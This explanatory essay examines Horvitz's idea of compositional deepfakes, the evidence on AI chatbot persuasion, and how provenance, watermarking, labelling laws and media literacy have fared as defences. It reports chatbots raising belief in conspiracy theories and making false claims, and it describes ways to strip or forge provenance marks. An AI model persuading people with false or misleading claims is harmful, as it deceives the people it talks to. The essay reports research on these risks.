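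Other results count against parts of Horvitz's design. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average. Telling a chatbot to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive. Telling it to use many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. However, the chatbots that were best at this also made more false claims.

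Those participants discussed policies, while Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested false explanations of events, which are closer to Horvitz's subject. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The two effects did not differ in size by a statistically significant amount, so the truth had no clear advantage on average.

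This is some evidence against Uscinski's view that better persuasion makes little difference. Political identification did not reliably predict how much a participant's belief changed. But the researchers chose theories that each participant was undecided about, and committed believers and sceptics may be harder to persuade.

Costello and colleagues also found that a second conversation correcting the chatbot's false claims reduced belief in the theories to below its starting level. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds. It could still increase belief to some extent by arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion, as much of the biolabs story does. One model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to promote them.

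Participants were also more cautious in public than in private. The researchers asked some of them to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Chatbots that argued for a theory had little effect on willingness to share, while those that argued against it made people much less willing to share posts supporting it. This matters because a synthetic history needs people to pass it on. However, participants received corrections immediately and were paid to read them, while the audience for real propaganda may never see one.

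Changing beliefs is also different from changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but found no evidence that a chatbot's effect on attitudes correlated with its effect on actions. An AGE simulator that predicted beliefs perfectly might therefore be poor at predicting whether people would vote or protest.

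*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, in a comparison that included four world champions of competitive debating. The experiments all tested conversation, however, not a set of forged recordings placed among real events. Hackenburg and Tappin's team found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same AI model, so a propagandist might do better to have chatbots argue for a synthetic history than to leave people to find the forged evidence themselves.

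### Which campaigns fit the definition

A compositional deepfake needs several coordinated fabrications that form a larger false history, so a single well-timed fake, such as the surrender video of President Zelenskyy, doesn't qualify. Neither do two election cases that Forman and Neikrie (2024) describe in *The Rise of Artificial History*: the robocalls to 20,000 people in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and, at least on their brief account, the deepfakes released during Slovakia's election campaign.

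Older propaganda sometimes fits the pattern better. In 1983 an obscure Indian newspaper printed an anonymous letter blaming the Pentagon for AIDS. The letter, which investigators later traced to the KGB, was part of a Soviet campaign called Operation Infektion. Shapiro and Mattmann (2024) write in *AI is Coming for the Past, too* that the campaign also used forged documents. It involved no deepfakes but otherwise matched the pattern, with a real epidemic, an obscure first source and several fabrications supporting one explanation.

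Two Russian operations in 2022 each contained part of the plan. Microsoft reports that on 7 March Russia claimed a maternity hospital in Mariupol was empty and in military use. Russian forces bombed the hospital two days later, and a Russian representative cited the earlier claim to dismiss the UN's concern as "fake news". Russia could prepare this explanation in advance because it controlled the bombing. Shortly before the invasion, Russia had also apparently blown up a car containing corpses and blamed Ukraine. Horvitz's timeline includes staged events of this kind, but Russia staged this one physically.

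The New Atlantis uses the car bombing to argue that propagandists prefer old methods because deepfakes are too expensive and difficult. It points out that investigators needed a week to disprove the bombing, whereas people exposed the Zelenskyy deepfake within minutes. The argument about cost has become less convincing. Forman and Neikrie describe a video-game fan who used AI to make newsreels from a world in which Nazi Germany won the war, with maps and the voice of the American newsreader Walter Cronkite. The fan presented them as fiction, so they are not compositional deepfakes, but they show that one hobbyist can produce a consistent set of false records. The argument about effectiveness is stronger, since propagandists have little reason to abandon a cheap method that works.

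Microsoft researchers, including Horvitz, still describe compositional deepfakes as a future development. Their report, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists them among "emerging and anticipated trends" and says that they "will surface", but gives no example. A successful one would be hard to recognise, because investigators would have to expose the separate fabrications and then show that the same people had planned them.

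## The defences Horvitz proposed and how they have fared

Horvitz proposed defences ranging from support for journalism to restraint by the laboratories that build the tools. He gave most attention to provenance, which companies and lawmakers have since done much to adopt.

### How a signed manifest works

Under the C2PA standard, the provenance record attached to a file is called a manifest. Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph. Its software collects statements about the photograph, such as which camera took it, when, and what an editor changed. It then computes a hard hash, a short code calculated from the whole image that changes completely if even one pixel changes. The software puts the statements and the hash into the manifest, signs it with a private key that the newspaper keeps secret, and attaches it to the photograph. A public certificate links the newspaper to a matching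 key that anyone can use to check the signature.

A reader's software checks the signature and confirms that the certificate is on a list of trusted signers. It then computes the hash of the image it received and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If a forger has altered the image, the hashes won't match, and if the forger has also replaced the hash in the manifest, the signature will be invalid. An honest editor cropping the photograph has to use compatible software, which records the crop and signs again.

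If every check succeeds, the image is the one that the newspaper signed, and nobody has changed the newspaper's statements since. The checks do not establish that those statements are true, or that the picture shows what its caption claims. Young and colleagues say that viewers should trust the content only as far as they trust the signer. A signer can also attach a manifest to an old file and describe its origin falsely.

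### Recovering a manifest that someone has removed

Removing a manifest is easy. A screenshot is a new file without one, and some social networks delete manifests when users upload pictures. A checker can use a watermark or a fingerprint to find the missing manifest.

Software adds an invisible watermark by slightly changing a file's pixels or sound to encode an identifying number. A decoder can often read the number even after someone has compressed or resized the file. A watermark holds little data, so the checker uses the number to look up the full manifest in a database.

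A fingerprint is computed from a file and adds nothing to it. One simple method shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. Compressing the picture barely changes these 64 digits, so a checker can search a database for an original whose digits are nearly the same. But two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and an edit that changes a picture's meaning, such as altering the name on a sign, may not change its fingerprint. A person therefore has to confirm the match.

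Watermark decoders sometimes miss a mark or find one that isn't there, and attackers can remove a mark or copy it to another file. If anyone can use the decoder, an attacker can keep altering a file until the decoder no longer finds the mark. Keeping the decoder private makes this harder, but then the public can't use it to check files.

### Provenance against a false history

In the invented dam example, the propagandist forges a recording and dates it April. If the propagandist made it in July, a signature that includes the time from an independent service would show the later date. Horvitz also suggested public ledgers, which are shared records that people can add to but cannot easily rewrite. If everyone entered a hash of each recording on the day they made it, the forged recording would have no April entry.

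The missing entry would be suspicious only if nearly all genuine recordings had one. Until then, the propagandist can say the recording is a leak, which nobody would have registered. A ledger could even help a propagandist who plants a false story early, as may have happened with the biolabs claim, because the story would have a genuine early entry.

A ledger would be more useful against someone who plants several versions of a story and deletes the ones that events contradict, because the entries for the deleted versions would remain. But nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, so investigators would still need a saved copy.

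Staged events are harder to deal with. If the propagandist films the July burglary with a real camera that signs its pictures, every statement in the manifest will be true, because the burglary did happen at that time and place. Only the explanation is false. The same would apply to genuine footage of the car bombing that Russia apparently staged before invading Ukraine. Horvitz wrote that there was work to do on extending provenance to "certifying reality itself", but signed footage of the burglary would not show who paid the burglar.

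### Microsoft's stress test

Horvitz's office commissioned the 2026 Microsoft study to examine the strengths and limits of provenance, watermarks and fingerprints. In it, Young and colleagues worked out what a checker would find after various attacks and errors. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure online service creates and signs the media, applies all three methods, and links each watermark and fingerprint to the stored manifest.

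In their scheme, a manifest check has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. Of the 75 combinations, they list 60 as possible. Only 20 give high confidence that the file is the one the signer signed, and none of these relies on a fingerprint alone. In 16 of them, the file has a valid manifest whose hash matches, so the other two checks make no difference. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

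These figures count kinds of outcome, so they don't mean that a third of files would pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to fail until C2PA is more common. A file that has lost its manifest can still pass by using its watermark, but only if it is otherwise unchanged, because the hash must match exactly. A screenshot may keep the watermark, but its hash will differ, and the study gives such cases low confidence.

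The study also examines reversal attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Suppose a genuine photograph embarrasses a government. A supporter of the government uses an AI editing tool to fill in a small patch of sky. The tool correctly records in a signed manifest that AI modified part of the picture, and it adds a watermark. The supporter then posts the edited copy. A crude checker that reads only the watermark labels the picture as AI-made, which gives the supporter an apparently neutral verdict that the photograph is fake. The attack works without breaking any cryptography or putting a false statement in the manifest.

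Young and colleagues recommend that checkers show a small copy of the original and mark the area that AI changed. A viewer could then see that only the sky was different. That would help people who open the details, but probably not those who see only a label while scrolling.

In the opposite attack, someone removes the marks from an AI-generated picture and signs it as a camera photograph with a certificate stolen from a real device. Even a good checker may accept it until someone reports the theft and the list of trusted signers changes.

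Social networks also differ in what they display. In the study's examples from early 2026, LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, automatically showed a test image's provenance. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the AI label appeared after the uploader chose to declare the use of AI, which a propagandist has no reason to do.

Offline cameras are a more basic problem for Horvitz's plan. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional camera without an internet connection cannot give high-confidence results. An owner with full control of a device can replace the software that writes the manifest, or have another program use the signing key. Recent phones are safer because they can detect some tampering. The study recommends secure enclaves, which are protected areas of the hardware, for cameras. Yet people who film atrocities often have cheap equipment and no connection, and they may have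 the greatest need to prove that their footage is real.

The study also predicts that states and organised criminals will be able to defeat all three methods, even in their best versions. States are the most likely to have the money and patience for a long compositional deepfake, so provenance will probably be better at protecting honest publishers than at exposing the most capable liars. An internal analysis of 14 kinds of harm, including disinformation and the liar's dividend, predicted that all three methods would be of little benefit against some of them. The study does not specify which ones.

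Young and colleagues address their advice to the whole industry, often phrasing it as what companies "should consider". The study contains no commitment by Microsoft to follow the advice.

### Laws on marking AI content

Horvitz wanted governments to consider "stiff penalties" for disinformation made with synthetic media, while protecting free speech. The largest new laws instead require AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

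The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This duty began on 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed that summer gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* describes this as the only extension to the Act's transparency article. The duty now applies to those older systems too. Providers that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

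The Act has also required clear labels on deepfakes since August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary, and following it does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act.

California also postponed its AI Transparency Act. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that an amendment moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to let users inspect provenance data, and from 2028 new cameras and recorders will have to offer to add it. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, reports that the chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules credit the Californian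 law with an "instrumental role" in their work.

California required both visible labels and hidden marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues objected that no such mark exists. Novices can remove visible labels with ordinary tools, and researchers have removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture or sound. Young and colleagues also warned that platforms might display unsigned data, such as the date a camera writes into a file, which anyone can edit.

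California changed the law again on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), providers no longer have to offer a visible label, but the hidden mark must still be extraordinarily difficult to remove. The mark must now also show whether AI created the content or only altered it, which would help a checker avoid the crude verdict in the sky example. Cropping, resizing and colour changes no longer count as AI alterations for this purpose. The amendment also removes the threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now covers small providers.

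The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that amendment, *SB 1000* (2026), lists targeted political disinformation among the harms that synthetic content could cause. But a propagandist can use an open-source model that adds no marks, so an unmarked file may still be fake. Marking is better suited to another purpose Horvitz mentioned, preventing people from mistaking satire and art for records of real events.

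US federal law addresses a different harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover a forged recording of a minister discussing a dam. The EU's summer amendment went further on intimate images by banning AI systems that make them without consent.

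Political deepfakes are harder to ban because American law strongly protects false and satirical political speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. Laws that require marking raise fewer free-speech objections because people can still publish what they like, but that also means they do little to punish the author of a synthetic history.

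### Media literacy and the liar's dividend

For media literacy, Horvitz relied on *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek et al., 2022), a study that appeared weeks before his paper. Inoculation shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explains how it works, so that they recognise it later. The researchers made five short videos on techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. In six controlled experiments with 6,464 participants, the videos helped people recognise the techniques and tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The researchers then showed videos as YouTube advertisements and tested 22,632 users with a single question. Recognition improved by about 5%.

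That effect is small, though a video advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply. The bigger problem is that the videos teach people to notice manipulative arguments, and a forged recording of two officials talking calmly about a dam might not contain any.

The training also wears off. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Written and video training could still work after a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. Reminders helped people retain what they had learned. A synthetic history can develop over years, so people would probably need repeated training.

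Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people better judges or just more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments with inoculation games and found that players became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, but no better at telling true from false. Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments and found that inoculation improved people's judgement without making them more suspicious overall. Two of these researchers had also worked on the 2022 study, but pooled data from many experiments is better evidence than a reanalysis of a few. Other kinds of media education may carry more risk. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checking, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that these could also reduce belief in true information.

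General suspicion creates the liar's dividend. Suppose a viewer puts the odds that a politician took a bribe at 1 to 10, then sees a video of it that they consider 100 times more likely to exist if the story is true than if it is false. By Bayes's rule, the odds become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If the viewer then learns that fakes are ten times more common than they had thought, that ratio drops from 100 to 10, and the probability falls to 50%. The politician can now dismiss the video more easily, even if it is real.

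The best experimental evidence comes from Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) in *The Liar's Dividend*. They showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called a text report misinformation gained more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked on both supporters and opponents, but it was largely ineffective when participants saw a video of the scandal.

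That last result suggests people still trusted video, but the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before realistic AI video was widely available. Someone would need to repeat them to find out whether video still offers the same protection.

A signed original is the strongest answer to a false claim of fakery, and Young and colleagues consider it the only one people can rely on. Software that detects AI content can help an attacker discredit a real photograph. The attacker asks a generator for a close copy, has a detector correctly identify the copy as synthetic, and uses the result as evidence against the original. As provenance becomes more widely used, viewers may also come to distrust genuine pictures that have no signature. Young and colleagues suggest that unsigned footage, such as a bystander's recording of an atrocity, would then need other evidence to support it.

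### Journalism, release limits and detecting campaigns

Horvitz's first proposed defence was journalism, the only one on his list that puts someone at the scene. He wanted trusted reporters on the ground and several independent recordings of the same event, including some from the public. Reporters would help with staged events, where provenance fails, because they can ask neighbours what they saw and find out who benefits. But this defence depends on funding for local reporting.

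Limits on releasing powerful tools have done little to restrict live face swaps, since anyone can download DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion. Horvitz expected voluntary restraint to help only in the short term, and assumed that the techniques would spread worldwide. California's latest amendment tries to control tools after release. According to Morrison Foerster, a provider that learns that a licensee has altered its system to evade the law must, within 72 hours, end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. This could work against a company that doesn't want to lose its contract, but it would hardly affect a foreign intelligence service.

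To detect whole campaigns, Horvitz proposed watching states with a record of disinformation for signs such as planting material and later removing it. The reconstructions of the biolabs story are the closest examples so far, but investigators made them after the claim had spread. He also suggested that defenders use adversarial generative explanation to predict false stories and warn people in advance. Defenders would find it as hard as propagandists do to predict what a population will believe, and a published warning could give someone the idea of spreading the story.

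Red-teaming has made more progress. In 2022 Horvitz asked how attackers might remove and replace manifests or watermarks, and the Microsoft study answers that question in detail. It also reports an experiment on AI detectors in which attackers could see only the detector's outputs. They succeeded 41% of the time at first, but only 2% after the researchers retrained the detector on the altered images. Young and colleagues claim only that this should stop less sophisticated attackers. Several of them helped design C2PA, the provenance system they were examining, so attacks by people with no stake in it would be a harder test.
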